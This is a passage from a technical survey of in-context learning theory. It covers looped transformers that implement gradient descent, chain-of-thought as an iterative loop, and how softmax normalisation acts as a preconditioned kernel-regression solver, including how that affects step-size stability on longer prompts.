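The formula also shows that training with more passes through the layer hardly reduces the best step size. With 10 standard normal examples in 10 dimensions, the best step is 0.476 for one pass and 0.457 for two. Overshooting raises the loss more when there are more passes, but the error along directions with small eigenvalues also becomes a larger share of the loss, and reducing that error takes a large step.

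A single shared matrix can do more than take equal steps, however. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis, works out the best shared preconditioner for two passes in two dimensions with C = I. Below 15 examples it is a multiple of the identity. From 15 examples on, the best matrices have the form

A = [a, b; −b, a],

with b different from zero, so each pass also rotates the direction of the gradient step.

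The two-example calculation in the previous section helps explain why a rotation is useful. There the eigenvalues were 1.6 and 0.4, and two passes with the best fixed step left 36% of the error. With a = 1, b = 0.75 and the same eigenvalues for S, two passes remove the error completely. The first pass moves error from one eigenvector to the other, and the second cancels it, so two identical layers do what would otherwise require two different step sizes.

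Ott's result agrees with the theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues in the limit, because A still approaches C^-1 as prompts get longer. For prompts of realistic length, though, the best loop may not be ordinary gradient descent. But the rotation may be a product of the simplified setting. In preliminary checks, it disappeared when Ott let the remaining attention weights vary, and the language model ALBERT, which shares weights across layers, showed no more rotation than BERT, which does not share them.

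### Chain of thought as a loop

A language model can also repeat a computation by writing an intermediate result and reading it back, as it does in chain-of-thought reasoning. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) studies a version in which the model writes vectors instead of words. The prompt ends with a token that holds the current guess for w, and a single linear attention layer produces the next guess as a new token.

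In this design the example tokens never change. The attention score between the newest guess w and example i is x_i·w − y_i, which is the residual with its sign reversed. Each example adds its score times −(η/n) x_i, and the sum is one gradient step.

Huang and colleagues prove that without intermediate guesses, the best possible layer takes the same single gradient step as before. With about log d intermediate guesses, the layer can recover w almost exactly from only slightly more than d examples. They also prove that gradient flow reaches such a layer from suitably structured starting weights. This result requires a far more realistic prompt length than the theorem about looped transformers does.

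Huang and colleagues used a much stronger training signal, though. They computed the correct sequence of gradient descent guesses with a step size they chose, then trained the model to predict each guess from the one before. Their result proves that training can teach a transformer to imitate gradient descent from worked examples, but not that a transformer would learn the procedure from final answers alone, as the looped models had to.

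Choosing the step in advance also avoids the problem from the roll-out test. The experiments used 20 examples in 10 dimensions and a step of 0.4, which is stable for eigenvalues up to 5. Large prompts with this ratio of examples to dimensions have a largest eigenvalue of about 2.9. The best step for a single pass, 0.65, would be stable only up to 3.1. The error was close to zero with 10 intermediate guesses and kept falling up to 40, compared with a minimum of about 1.8 for a single pass.

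At test time the model takes its own earlier estimates as input instead of the correct ones, so its errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the errors stay bounded if every eigenvalue of the input covariance, multiplied by η, lies between 0 and 2 with some margin at both ends. Each step then shrinks the errors from earlier steps, so their total stays finite, like the sum of a geometric series. Under the same condition, the model can take more steps than it took in training.

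### More loops than in training

Looped regression models can also benefit from extra passes. Gatmiry and colleagues trained models with two or five loops, and the loss kept falling when they ran the models for more loops, both on prompts like those in training and on prompts with a different input covariance. Their theorem for unfamiliar prompts requires the covariance of the examples to lie between ζC and (2 − ζ)C for some positive ζ. When A is close to C^-1, this condition is again the stability threshold for a step size of one.

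The difference from the roll-out test is probably due to the prompts as much as the training. A looped model also diverges on any prompt whose largest eigenvalue exceeds the limit, so extra loops help on average only if such prompts are very rare. When n = d, the best step size is almost at the limit, whether the model is trained for one pass or two.

Looped language models have no known matrix K that would give a threshold, but researchers can measure how much each extra pass changes the output. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) compares models trained with a fixed number of passes to models trained with a random number. A model trained with two passes did not diverge when it ran for six, but its next-word probabilities kept drifting. At passes four to six, they changed by 0.02 to 0.03 nats per pass (a unit for the difference between distributions), and the loss did not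 fall.

In models trained with two to four passes, each pass changed the internal state by 0.5 to 0.8 times as much as the pass before, so these models behaved more like a convergent iteration. Varying the number of passes from one to six during training made the changes smaller overall, although they briefly grew in one block, by 9% and then 5%. Unlike training with a fixed number of passes, training with a varied number favors models whose state stops changing after the last pass.

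According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), another looped language model, Huginn, reaches a stable output by the middle of its loop, and halving its number of passes does not reduce its accuracy. Within each pass, however, predictions read from the intermediate layers differ greatly from the final prediction, as much in the last pass as in the first. Convergence is therefore a property of the whole block, as it was for the three learned steps of Ahn and colleagues.

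Looped layers can diverge during training. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) compares the same six-layer block looped 6, 9 and 12 times. With 12 loops, the training loss stayed high while the size of the internal state kept growing. Training did not collapse with 6 or 9 loops, but the loss was higher with 9 than with 6.

One remedy is to damp every update, much like the factor of 0.75 in the roll-out test. The models in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) do this and run until the internal state stops changing, so harder inputs receive more passes. Another remedy is to normalise the state after each pass and feed the original input back in. Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, proves that this combination reliably allows stable end states that depend on the input, while without the input fed back in, the end states cannot depend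 on it strongly. The constructed gradient descent loops don't need this step because their weights leave the example inputs in the tokens unchanged.

A looped layer can keep its numbers bounded and still give the wrong answer. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) trains a looped linear transformer to find the direction in which a set of vectors varies most. The transformer learns to multiply a starting vector by XX^T on every pass and rescale the result to length one, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. This growth is useful here because only the direction matters. A gradient descent loop with too large a step amplifies the same component, and rescaling its residuals would keep them finite without solving the regression problem.

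Settling also doesn't show which algorithm a model has learned. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) examines 64 looped transformers that all solved their training tasks perfectly and settled well before their last pass. On longer problems, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 100%, and models that differed only in their random seed ranged from 10% to 95%. Skipping or adding passes after a model has settled doesn't change its output, whatever the earlier passes computed, so a test of the algorithm has to examine the passes before the model settles.

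## Softmax attention as a row-normalised kernel solver

The convergence calculations so far left out the softmax denominator. Standard transformers include it, so each layer divides a token's update by that token's total similarity to the examples. This division makes the updates stable on prompts where plain kernel attention would diverge. It can also change the function the updates converge to.

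### From attention scores to D^-1 K

Suppose the attention score between two tokens is −‖x_i − x_j‖²/2h², where h is the bandwidth. Exponentiating the score gives the Gaussian kernel k(x_i, x_j), and softmax then divides by the sum over all examples. In the update of token j, example i therefore has the weight

k(x_i, x_j) / s_j,  with  s_j = Σ_m k(x_m, x_j).

These weights for all n examples form the matrix D^-1 K, where K is the kernel matrix and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums s_1, …, s_n. Each row of D^-1 K therefore sums to one.

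Attention scores are inner products, not distances, but the two are closely related:

−‖x_i − x_j‖²/2h² = (x_i·x_j − ½‖x_i‖² − ½‖x_j‖²)/h².

An inner product can produce the right-hand side if each token stores its squared length as an extra entry. The term with ‖x_j‖² is the same for every example i, so it cancels in the softmax. If all inputs have the same length, the term with ‖x_i‖² cancels too, and ordinary inner-product scores are enough.

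With the gradient descent weights from the earlier constructions, a softmax layer changes each output slot to

r_j ← r_j − (η/s_j) Σ_i k(x_i, x_j) r_i.

Each token now has its own step size, η/s_j, which is smaller where examples are crowded together. The residuals at the examples follow r_{l+1} = (I − ηD^-1 K) r_l, so D^-1 acts as a preconditioner. Multiplying both sides of Kα = y by D^-1 keeps the same solution but changes the eigenvalues that control convergence.

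The eigenvalues of D^-1 K lie between 0 and 1. They are the same as those of the symmetric matrix D^(-1/2) K D^(-1/2), so they are real and nonnegative. Multiplying a list of numbers by D^-1 K replaces each number with a weighted average of the list, so no eigenvalue exceeds 1. A list of equal numbers is unchanged, so the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1. If K is invertible, the residuals therefore converge to zero for any prompt and any η between 0 and 2.

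In the two-example calculation, with outputs 1 and 0 and similarity 0.6, both row sums are 1.6. A softmax layer with η = 1.5 makes the same update as plain kernel attention with a step size of 1.5/1.6 = 0.94 and converges, whereas plain kernel attention with η = 1.5 diverged. Dividing by the row sums also helps on longer prompts, where the sums grow with the number of examples.

When all row sums are equal, normalisation only rescales the step. When the examples are unevenly spread, it also changes how quickly different parts of the residual shrink relative to one another. For ten examples with similarity 0.9 to one another and an eleventh far from all of them, K has eigenvalues 9.1, 1 and 0.1. Without normalisation, the step size η must stay below 0.22 for the updates to converge, and at η = 0.2 each layer removes only a fifth of the residual at the isolated example. With softmax and η =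 1, one layer fits both the isolated example and the average of the cluster. Differences between residuals within the cluster still shrink by only about 1% per layer, and the condition number is 91 with or without normalisation.

### The limit at a new query

The query's update is divided by s_x, the sum of the similarities in k_x. After many layers its prediction is the sum of all the updates,

f(x) = (η/s_x) k_x^T (r_0 + r_1 + r_2 + …).

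Each list of residuals is I − ηD^-1 K times the previous one, so the series adds up to (ηD^-1 K)^-1 y, which is K^-1 D y/η. The step size cancels, leaving

f(x) = k_x^T K^-1 D y / s_x.

This function fits every example. If the query coincides with example j, then k_x is the j-th column of K, and k_x^T K^-1 picks out the j-th entry of Dy, which is s_j y_j. Dividing by s_x = s_j gives y_j. At other queries, the limit generally differs from kernel interpolation, k_x^T K^-1 y. In the two-example calculation, the query has similarities 0.9 and 0.6, so s_x = 1.5. Kernel interpolation gives 0.84375, while the limit is 0.84375 × 1.6/1.5 = 0.9.

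Running the layers with η = 1 confirms this. The first layer predicts 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 and leaves residuals of 0.375 and −0.375. These lie along (1, −1), where D^-1 K has eigenvalue 0.25, so each later layer multiplies them by 0.75. The second layer adds (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.375/1.5 = 0.075 to the prediction, and each later addition is 0.75 times the previous one. The prediction therefore converges to 0.6 + 0.075/0.25 = 0.9.

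The gap can be much larger away from the examples. In the background section's example, where the output is 3 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, kernel interpolation predicts −0.75 at x = 2, while the softmax limit is −0.75 × 1.5/0.5625 = −2. As x increases further, interpolation returns to 0 because all the similarities approach 0, but the softmax limit approaches −3 because dividing by s_x cancels their decay.

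A change of kernel accounts for the difference. Let s(x) be the sum of the similarities between x and the examples, and define

k̃(x, x') = k(x, x') / (s(x) s(x')).

Putting k̃ into the interpolation formula gives exactly the softmax limit. Each softmax layer is also an exact functional gradient step with k̃, on a squared error that weights example i by s_i. The stack therefore still performs kernel regression, but with a kernel that depends on the inputs in the prompt. If all outputs equal 1, the softmax limit is 1 everywhere, while ordinary interpolation in the two-example calculation gives 1.5/1.6 ≈ 0.94 at the query. Reproducing constant outputs exactly could help on data with an unknown average, but ordinary interpolation is optimal on noiseless data from a zero-mean Gaussian process with kernel k.

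In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with six examples per prompt, exponential attention overtook softmax in deeper networks. The different limit may help explain this, although trained layers need not follow this calculation exactly.

### Recovering the standard prediction

A ridge term removes the discrepancy if the layer divides it by the same sum. Kang and colleagues use the update

f(x) ← (1 − ηλ/s_x) f(x) + (η/s_x) Σ_i k(x_i, x) (y_i − f(x_i)).

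Once the prediction stops changing, the two terms with η balance, and s_x cancels:

λf(x) = Σ_i k(x_i, x) (y_i − f(x_i)).

Evaluated at the examples, this equation gives the remaining residuals as λ(K + λI)^-1 y. Substituting them into the right-hand side gives f(x) = k_x^T (K + λI)^-1 y, the ordinary ridge prediction. Dividing only the sum by s_x, and not the ridge term, would change the limit from 2/3 to 0.639 in the example with λ = 0.2.

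The other remedy keeps the coefficients α in the example tokens and updates them by

α ← α + ηD^-1 (y − (K + λI)α).

The final prediction for the query is k_x^T α, without normalisation. With λ = 0, the coefficients in the example converge to 1.5625 and −0.9375. A softmax read-out would give their weighted average, 0.5625, and multiplying this by s_x = 1.5 recovers the unnormalised prediction, 0.84375.

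The table compares the three procedures on the example, all with η = 1.

| Updates | Plain softmax at the query | Ridge term, λ = 0.2 | Read-out from coefficients, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.595 | 0.633 |
| 4 | 0.773 | 0.657 | 0.725 |
| 10 | 0.877 | 0.678 | 0.823 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0.667 | 0.844 |

A very small ridge term corrects the prediction slowly, because the query's slot loses only a fraction ηλ/s_x of its content per layer. With λ = 0.01 and η = 1, the prediction is 0.88 after 20 layers and 0.86 after 100, and it eventually converges to 0.83. In a transformer of ordinary depth, a tiny ridge term therefore barely changes the plain softmax result, so the read-out from coefficients is the more practical remedy.

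Both remedies need s_x, which softmax computes for its denominator and then discards. Kang and colleagues' architecture uses the denominator directly. Yan and colleagues recover s_x within a standard transformer with softmax attention and ReLU MLPs, and combine a ridge term with the read-out from coefficients.

### A solver made of attention and MLPs

In the construction by Yan and colleagues, each example's token stores x_i, y_i, ‖x_i‖², the coefficient α_i and a few intermediate results. The coefficients start at zero.

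The network first recovers the row sums with the help of a dummy token, an extra token at the start of the prompt. A flag in this token sets its score with every example to exactly zero, so it contributes exp(0) = 1 to each softmax denominator. Only the dummy token has a nonzero value, equal to 1. Attention therefore writes

1/(1 + s_i)

into the token of example i. An MLP then applies the function t/(1 − t), which turns this number into 1/s_i. In the two-example calculation, attention gives 1/2.6 = 0.385, and the MLP turns it into 0.625 = 1/1.6. Yan and colleagues compare the dummy token to the marker that many language models place at the beginning of a text.

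Each Richardson step then takes two transformer blocks. In the first, attention computes the entries of D^-1 Kα, the only part of the update that needs information from other tokens. This part is exact, because D^-1 K is what softmax produces. The MLP of the second block adds

η (y_i − λα_i)/s_i − η (D^-1 Kα)_i

to α_i, using only numbers already in the example's token.

After the last iteration, the query attends to the examples and to itself. Its own coefficient is zero and its similarity to itself is 1, so it receives k_x^T α/(1 + s_x). One MLP computes 1 + s_x from an earlier result, and another multiplies the attention output by this factor to recover k_x^T α. The construction uses three blocks for preparation, two per iteration and two for the read-out, so L iterations need 2L + 5 blocks, each with at most one attention head.

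### Depth, width and the number of examples

Yan and colleagues prove that, for bounded inputs and outputs, this network can come within Cε of the exact ridge prediction, where the constant C does not depend on n. It does so with on the order of log(1/ε) iterations and MLPs of width on the order of √(n/ε).

The width comes from the arithmetic. A ReLU MLP computes piecewise-linear functions, so it can only approximate a reciprocal or a product. It builds products from squares, using

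ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4,

and approximates each square with straight segments. With m segments the error is of order 1/m². The proof typically needs an accuracy of about ε/n, which takes of order √(n/ε) segments. The errors made in one iteration do not accumulate without limit, because later iterations shrink them along with everything else.

The depth depends on the smallest eigenvalue of D^-1(K + λI). Each similarity is at most 1, so each row sum is at most n, and the ridge term adds at least λ/n to every eigenvalue. Apart from the approximation errors, each iteration therefore removes at least a fraction ηλ/n of the error, measured in a suitable norm. In the theorem, λ = nλ_0 with λ_0 fixed, so this fraction is the same for every prompt length.

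For data with a fixed noise level, however, the best ridge parameter λ is the noise variance σ², so λ should stay fixed as the number of examples n grows. This makes λ_0 = λ/n shrink, so the guaranteed error reduction per iteration is smaller on longer prompts. The constant C also grows, since it is of order λ_0^(-3/2). The theorem then gives a depth of order n log(n/ε), and the bound on the width grows even faster.

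At least part of the slowdown is real. As examples crowd together, each one's step size η/s_i shrinks, so the network takes longer to fit small differences between neighbours. Kang and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs and a Gaussian kernel, the condition number of D^-1(K + σ²I) grows in proportion to n, so a depth of order n log(1/ε) is enough with the best fixed step. They caution that this applies to a constrained construction with a single step size and may not describe practical networks.

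### Comparing trained layers with solver steps

To find out whether ordinary training leads to such a solver, Yan and colleagues looked for one in the 12-layer networks mentioned earlier, which had 8 attention heads. Each training prompt contained up to 40 examples in five dimensions, with the function drawn from a Gaussian process of bandwidth 1. They trained separate networks on inputs that were uniform in a cube, normally distributed or uniform on a sphere. Training took 500,000 steps, each with 64 new prompts.

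To get a prediction from every layer, they froze the trained network and fitted a linear probe to each layer's output at the query. The error fell smoothly from layer to layer. With 40 examples, the final error was higher than that of exact ridge regression by 1% for normal inputs, 4% for uniform inputs and 15% for spherical inputs.

Of four classical methods compared step by step with the network's layer-by-layer predictions, preconditioned Richardson iteration produced the most similar error curves. Conjugate gradient, a faster solver that chooses a new direction and step size each time, levelled off after a few steps. Gradient descent and an accelerated version of it did not reach the network's accuracy within 200 steps.

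Yan and colleagues also compared the errors on individual prompts. For each layer, they found the solver step whose errors across a prompt had the highest cosine similarity to the layer's errors. On spherical inputs, the best-matching Richardson step rose almost linearly from layer 2 to layer 10, with an R² of 0.976.

The poor showing of gradient descent does not count against the functional gradient descent of the earlier sections. The baseline here minimises the regression loss with respect to the coefficients α, and its update is

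α ← α − ηK((K + λI)α − y).

The extra factor of K raises the condition number to at least the second power, so the method will be slow. Functional gradient descent, which is Richardson iteration without the preconditioner, does not have this factor, but it is not among the four baselines.

Tests on spherical inputs could hardly distinguish preconditioned from plain Richardson iteration. With 40 random points on the sphere and this kernel, the row sums average about 17 and vary by only about 7%, so the row-sum matrix D is close to a multiple of the identity. With a well-chosen step size, the two iterations are then nearly the same. The match on spherical inputs supports a Richardson-like correction of residuals, but it provides little evidence about row normalisation.

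The trained networks cannot be copies of the construction either. Twelve blocks in the construction's layout can run only three iterations. The networks also process the prompt from left to right, so an example's token cannot attend to later examples, whereas in the construction every example can attend to all the others.

The theorem does not explain their accuracy either. With λ equal to the training noise variance, 0.0025, and 40 examples, λ_0 is 0.0000625. Even with η = 1, reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial value would take about 74,000 iterations at the guaranteed rate. The error actually falls much faster because outputs from a Gaussian process lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, which the iteration fits first.

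### Changing the attention, the kernel and the noise

If softmax and the Gaussian kernel are responsible for the match, removing either should weaken it. Yan and colleagues first replaced softmax with linear attention. No single classical method then matched both the error curves and the steady progress through the layers on all three input distributions. This change removes both the exponential and the normalisation, so it tests them together.

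Another control used an arc-cosine kernel, which is related to wide ReLU networks, instead of a Gaussian kernel to generate the functions. Preconditioned Richardson iteration had the highest similarity in 7 of the 12 layers, compared with 11 with the Gaussian kernel, and R² fell to 0.93. The match weakened but did not disappear, so some of it seems to come from gradual error correction in general, which many iterative procedures share.

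Varying the number of heads from one to eight made little difference, which is consistent with the construction, since it uses only one head. Wider networks were more accurate up to a point, after which their error stayed close to that of exact ridge regression. In networks with 24 layers, Richardson iteration was still the closest method for bandwidths of 1 and 2, which gave condition numbers of about 3,000 and 10,000. The steady progression was clearest in the earlier layers, so doubling the depth did not double the number of apparent Richardson steps.

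The noise test, which earlier suggested early stopping, also shows which ridge parameter λ the networks use. Each entry below is an error divided by the error of ridge regression with the best λ for the test noise. "Fixed ridge" is exact ridge regression with λ set to the training noise variance.

| Inputs | Method | Test noise 0.001 | Test noise 0.05 (as in training) | Test noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
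| Spherical | Network | 1.21 | 1.15 | 4.30 |
| Spherical | Fixed ridge | 1.03 | 1.00 | 5.59 |
| Uniform | Network | 1.06 | 1.04 | 2.90 |
| Uniform | Fixed ridge | 1.01 | 1.00 | 3.37 |
| Normal | Network | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Normal | Fixed ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

With noisy outputs, the networks did much worse than a predictor that adapts to the noise. They behaved as if training had stored a single value of λ in their weights, as in the construction. A different algorithm trained at a single noise level could have the same limitation, so similar errors alone cannot show which algorithm the networks use.

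### Classification: a step size that depends on the query

In classification, the same denominator affects how confident a prediction is. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, derive its effect from the class scores that one softmax layer gives the query. For inputs of length one, these are

(c/s_x) Σ_i k(x_i, x) y_i,

where y_i is now the label vector of example i and c is a constant set by the weights. An ordinary kernel gradient step from zero has η/n in place of c/s_x. The softmax layer therefore takes a kernel gradient step with

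η = c / (s_x/n).

The step size is inversely proportional to the average similarity between the query and the examples, so it varies with both the prompt and the query.

Changing the step size multiplies all class scores by the same positive number, so it cannot change which class has the highest score. This explains why, in the earlier experiments, a constant step with the best kernel width was nearly as accurate as the full softmax layer. But in regression, the division changes the prediction.

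Suppose there are two classes, A and B. One query has many neighbours, with a total similarity of 6 to examples of class A and 4 to examples of class B. Another has a total similarity of 1 to class A and 0 to class B. With a constant step that uses these totals as scores, the predicted probability of class A is 0.88 for the first query and 0.73 for the second, even though only the first query has neighbours from both classes. Softmax attention with c = 5 changes the scores to 3 and 2 for the first query and 5 and 0 for the second, so the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.99.

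Dragutinović and colleagues tested this effect on a two-dimensional version of their task, with the points on a circle. Each of the five classes had 20 points regardless of how much of the circle it covered, so points were crowded where several small classes met. From 10,000 prompts they selected 3,996 with clearly uneven point densities and placed the query in either the densest or the sparsest region. The best constant step size differed between the two cases, so any single value was a compromise. The adaptive step size nearly suited both.

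The benefit depends on this way of generating data, in which points with many neighbours are usually hard to classify. In other data, many neighbours might all belong to one class. A softmax layer gives that class the score c whether there is one nearby example or fifty, since only the proportions matter. With noisy labels, fifty examples should justify more confidence than one. Adding a dummy token with a value of zero would make the score increase with the number of nearby examples, because it would become c s_x/(1 + s_x).

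Trained layers matched this adaptive step slightly less well in ten dimensions, which the researchers attribute to unfinished training. In one variant, they added an MLP and trained on only 16 ways of labelling the space, few enough for the network to memorise. Accuracy on new labellings rose and then fell. The attention weights resembled the construction for the adaptive gradient step when accuracy was near its peak, but no longer did by the end of training.

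## Longer prompts: how the number of examples lowers the step-size limit

A trained transformer uses the same weights for prompts of many lengths, so its step size is fixed. In plain kernel attention, each extra example adds a kernel term to every update, which lowers the largest step size at which the updates converge. Kang and colleagues work out how fast this limit falls as the number of examples grows and how much of the effect row normalisation removes.

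### Why the limit falls

With a ridge term λ, the stability threshold is 2/(λ_max + λ), so what matters is how the largest eigenvalue λ_max depends on the number of examples n. For any list of numbers v, the ratio v^T K v / v^T v is at most λ_max. If v is a list of ones, this ratio is the average row sum of K. Suppose every input has similarity 1 to itself and two different examples have similarity ρ on average. Then

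λ_max ≥ 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The eigenvalues of K also add up to n, the sum of its diagonal entries, so λ_max cannot exceed n. Therefore λ_max grows in proportion to n, and the threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Kang and colleagues prove this for a Gaussian kernel and normally distributed inputs in a fixed number of dimensions d, where ρ approaches a constant between 0 and 1. They also prove it for the linear kernel. If the inputs have an average squared length of one, the linear kernel matrix has d nonzero eigenvalues, all close to n/d in long prompts, so the threshold is close to 2d/n.

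The argument assumes that new examples are close to earlier ones. If every new example were far from all the others, K would stay close to the identity matrix and the threshold would hardly change. But inputs from one fixed distribution cannot all stay far apart as their number grows.

In one of the experiments below, the inputs have 8 dimensions, the kernel's bandwidth is 0.8 and the noise variance is 0.2. The average similarity between two inputs is 0.27. For a typical prompt, the step-size threshold is at most 0.11 with 64 examples, 0.057 with 128 and 0.037 with 200.

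### A fixed step on short and long prompts

In the two-example calculation, the kernel matrix has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, and the threshold without a ridge term is 1.25. If the prompt contains each example m times, every layer adds m identical bumps instead of one, which has the same effect as multiplying η by m. The nonzero eigenvalues become 1.6m and 0.4m, and the threshold becomes 1.25/m. The copies add no new information, so the correct interpolation is still 0.84375.

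A step of 1, the best fixed step for the original prompt, already fails at m = 2, where the threshold is 0.625. The first three predictions are 1.8, −1.44 and 5.83.

Training on longer prompts would favour a smaller step, but that step would work poorly on short prompts. The table shows the prediction after 12 layers with η = 0.1, the best fixed step for m = 10.

| Copies of each example | Prediction after 12 layers |
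|---|---|
| 1 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.818 |
| 10 | 0.842 |
| 15 | −25.7 |
| 20 | about −6,000 |

On the shortest prompt, the updates move toward the right answer, but 12 updates cover only two-thirds of the distance. On the two longest prompts, the updates diverge. Kang and colleagues expect both failures in a network trained on a limited range of prompt lengths. Its step size has to be small enough for the longest training prompts and large enough for the updates to finish within the available layers, but neither requirement covers lengths outside the training range.

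Giving each layer its own step size does not solve the problem, because a schedule fitted more closely to one range of eigenvalues can increase the error faster outside that range. The two-layer Chebyshev schedule from the earlier calculation was designed for eigenvalues between 0.4 and 1.6. With two copies of each example, the largest eigenvalue is 3.2. The schedule multiplies the error along the corresponding eigenvector by 5.7, compared with 4.8 for two layers with η = 1.

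### How row normalisation changes the limit

Softmax divides each row of K by its sum, which gives D^-1 K. In the illustration every row sum is 1.6m, so the nonzero eigenvalues of D^-1 K are 1 and 0.25 for every m. If the network stores the coefficients α and computes the prediction from them without normalising, 12 layers with step size η = 1.6 predict 0.842 however many copies the prompt contains.

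For the Gaussian kernel with noise variance σ², Kang and colleagues prove that the largest eigenvalue of D^-1 (K + σ²I) lies between 1 and 1 + σ². The upper bound holds because each example's row sum includes its similarity to itself and is therefore at least 1. So any step size η below 2/(1 + σ²) is stable at the examples for every prompt length. With σ² = 0.2, this allows step sizes up to about 1.67.

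Dividing every update by n would also keep the step-size limit from falling as n grows, since λ_max/n is at most 1. But this would shrink the step for an isolated example to η/n, even though it has no neighbours that could cause overshooting. Dividing by row sums instead gives that example almost the full step η.

Yan and colleagues measured the step-size limits on prompts with Gaussian, uniform and spherical inputs. As prompts grew longer, the limit fell substantially for plain Richardson iteration but stayed nearly constant for the row-normalised version. The two versions had similar condition numbers and, with the best fixed step for each, needed about the same number of iterations to reach a given accuracy.

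### Predicting a distribution

Kang and colleagues tested normalisation in networks that output a probability distribution for the missing value. For Gaussian-process data this distribution is normal, so the network only has to output its mean and variance. The variance comes from a second copy of the ridge iteration that uses the similarities k_x instead of the outputs y.

An extra attention layer at the start computes those similarities. The query's token holds a 1 in its output slot, and every token attends only to the query. With unnormalised attention, example i receives k(x_i, x) times 1, which it stores in a separate slot. The later layers then update two estimates in parallel, one of the mean μ and one of the reduction in variance due to the examples.

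To express the result as probabilities, the construction divides the range of possible outputs into bins. An MLP converts μ and the variance τ into μ/τ and −1/(2τ), and a linear layer gives the bin with midpoint z the score

zμ/τ − z²/(2τ).

This is the logarithm of the normal density at z, apart from a constant shared by all bins. A softmax over the bins removes the constant and gives the probabilities. In the two-example calculation with noise variance 0.2, μ is 2/3 and τ is 0.5, so a bin centred at 1 gets a score of 1/3 and a bin centred at 0 gets a score of 0. If the two bins have the same width, the first is therefore 1.4 times as probable as the second.

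Kang and colleagues bound the error of the whole distribution by the sum of four terms, which account for unfinished iterations, the MLP's approximation error, the width of the bins and the probability of outputs outside the range. In networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 bins, the error fell as they added layers or bins. These experiments test the attention layers more than the MLP, because the researchers fixed the conversion from μ and τ according to their theoretical formula, except for two learned scale factors in the more flexible networks.

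A step that is too large can make the variance estimate negative and therefore invalid, a problem the mean doesn't have. In the two-example calculation with η = 1.2, just above the ridge threshold of 1.11, the first layer subtracts an estimated reduction of 1.404 from a starting variance of 1.2, leaving −0.204. If the network used this value in the formula for the scores, the bins at the two ends of the range would become the most probable.

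### Training with and without normalisation

The main test of normalisation used the 8-dimensional data described above. Kang and colleagues trained two networks with 32 layers and 256 bins on prompts of 64 to 128 examples, one with plain kernel attention and one with row-normalised attention. They then tested both on prompts of 40 to 200 examples and measured the total variation distance between the predicted and exact distributions. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

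The unnormalised network's error rose sharply outside the training range, while the normalised network's error remained stable. The step-size argument predicts this, and the calculated thresholds are consistent with it, since a step at the limit for 128 examples is well above the limit for 200.

The networks were more restricted than ordinary transformers, however. Their key and query matrices were diagonal, and most other weights were fixed at zero, following the Richardson construction. Each layer learned its own values for the remaining weights. The experiment therefore shows how a network already structured as a solver behaves with and without normalisation, but it is weaker evidence about whether an unrestricted transformer would fail for the same reason.

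### What normalisation leaves unsolved

A stable step size guarantees that the updates converge, but the number of layers they need can still grow. Adding noise to the repeated-example illustration shows why. With λ = 0.2 and m ≥ 2 copies of each example, D^-1 (K + λI) has eigenvalues close to 1 and 0.25, and an eigenvalue of 0.2/(1.6m) for output patterns that differ between copies of the same example. The condition number is 8m + 1 with or without normalisation, so it rises from 17 for two copies to 81 for ten.

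The same effect explains why Kang and colleagues earlier found that the condition number grows in proportion to n, so a depth of order n log(1/ε) is enough. The largest eigenvalue stays between 1 and 1 + σ², while the smallest lies between σ²/s_max and (1 + σ²)/s_max, where s_max is the largest row sum and grows in proportion to n.

Without a noise term, the conditioning would be worse. For the Gaussian kernel, the condition number of K grows at least as fast as exp(γn^(1/d)) divided by a power of n, for some positive constant γ.

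The delay shows up at the query, whose slot loses only a fraction ηλ/s_x of its content per layer. In the illustration, the query's total similarity s_x is 1.5m. With λ = 0.2 and η = 1, the fraction is 13% for the original prompt and 1.3% for ten copies. Reducing a leftover error at the query to a tenth of its size therefore takes 17 layers for the original prompt and 172 for ten copies.

With ten copies, the exact ridge prediction is 0.820. The normalised layers reach 0.862 after 15 updates and have fallen only to 0.835 after 100. The variance also converges slowly. After 32 updates it is 0.363, below the exact value of 0.398, so the network's predictions would be overconfident.

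The stability guarantee covers the examples but not every query. An example's row sum is at least 1, but the query's sum, s_x, leaves out the query itself, so it can be close to zero. Each layer multiplies the query slot's old content by 1 − ησ²/s_x, which is below −1 when s_x < ησ²/2. With η = 1 and σ² = 0.2, the prediction would diverge for any query whose similarities add up to less than 0.1.

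Such queries are rare when they come from the same distribution as a long list of examples, but they may matter more in practice. Kang and colleagues trained a normalised network on synthetic data resembling house prices in Sacramento, then gave it the real prices. Its predictions closely matched those of an exact Gaussian process except in areas with no nearby observations. The construction is weakest in those areas, but a trained network could also fail there for other reasons.

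### Depth and prompt length in trained networks

To test the effect of depth, Kang and colleagues trained normalised networks with 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers on 16-dimensional data. Training prompts ranged from 64 examples to a maximum of 128, 256 or 512, and test prompts had up to 1,024. Deeper networks and those trained on a wider range of lengths generally did better beyond the training range. At a fixed depth and training range, the distance from the exact solution grew with test prompt length.

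The table shows how often the true output fell inside an interval that should contain it 90% of the time, for networks trained on 64 to 256 examples.

| Kernel bandwidth | Test examples | 8 layers | 16 layers | 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 256 | 90.4% | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| 0.4 | 1,024 | 89.6% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| 0.8 | 256 | 89.0% | 90.1% | 90.5% |
| 0.8 | 1,024 | 84.8% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
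| 1.6 | 256 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| 1.6 | 1,024 | 88.3% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
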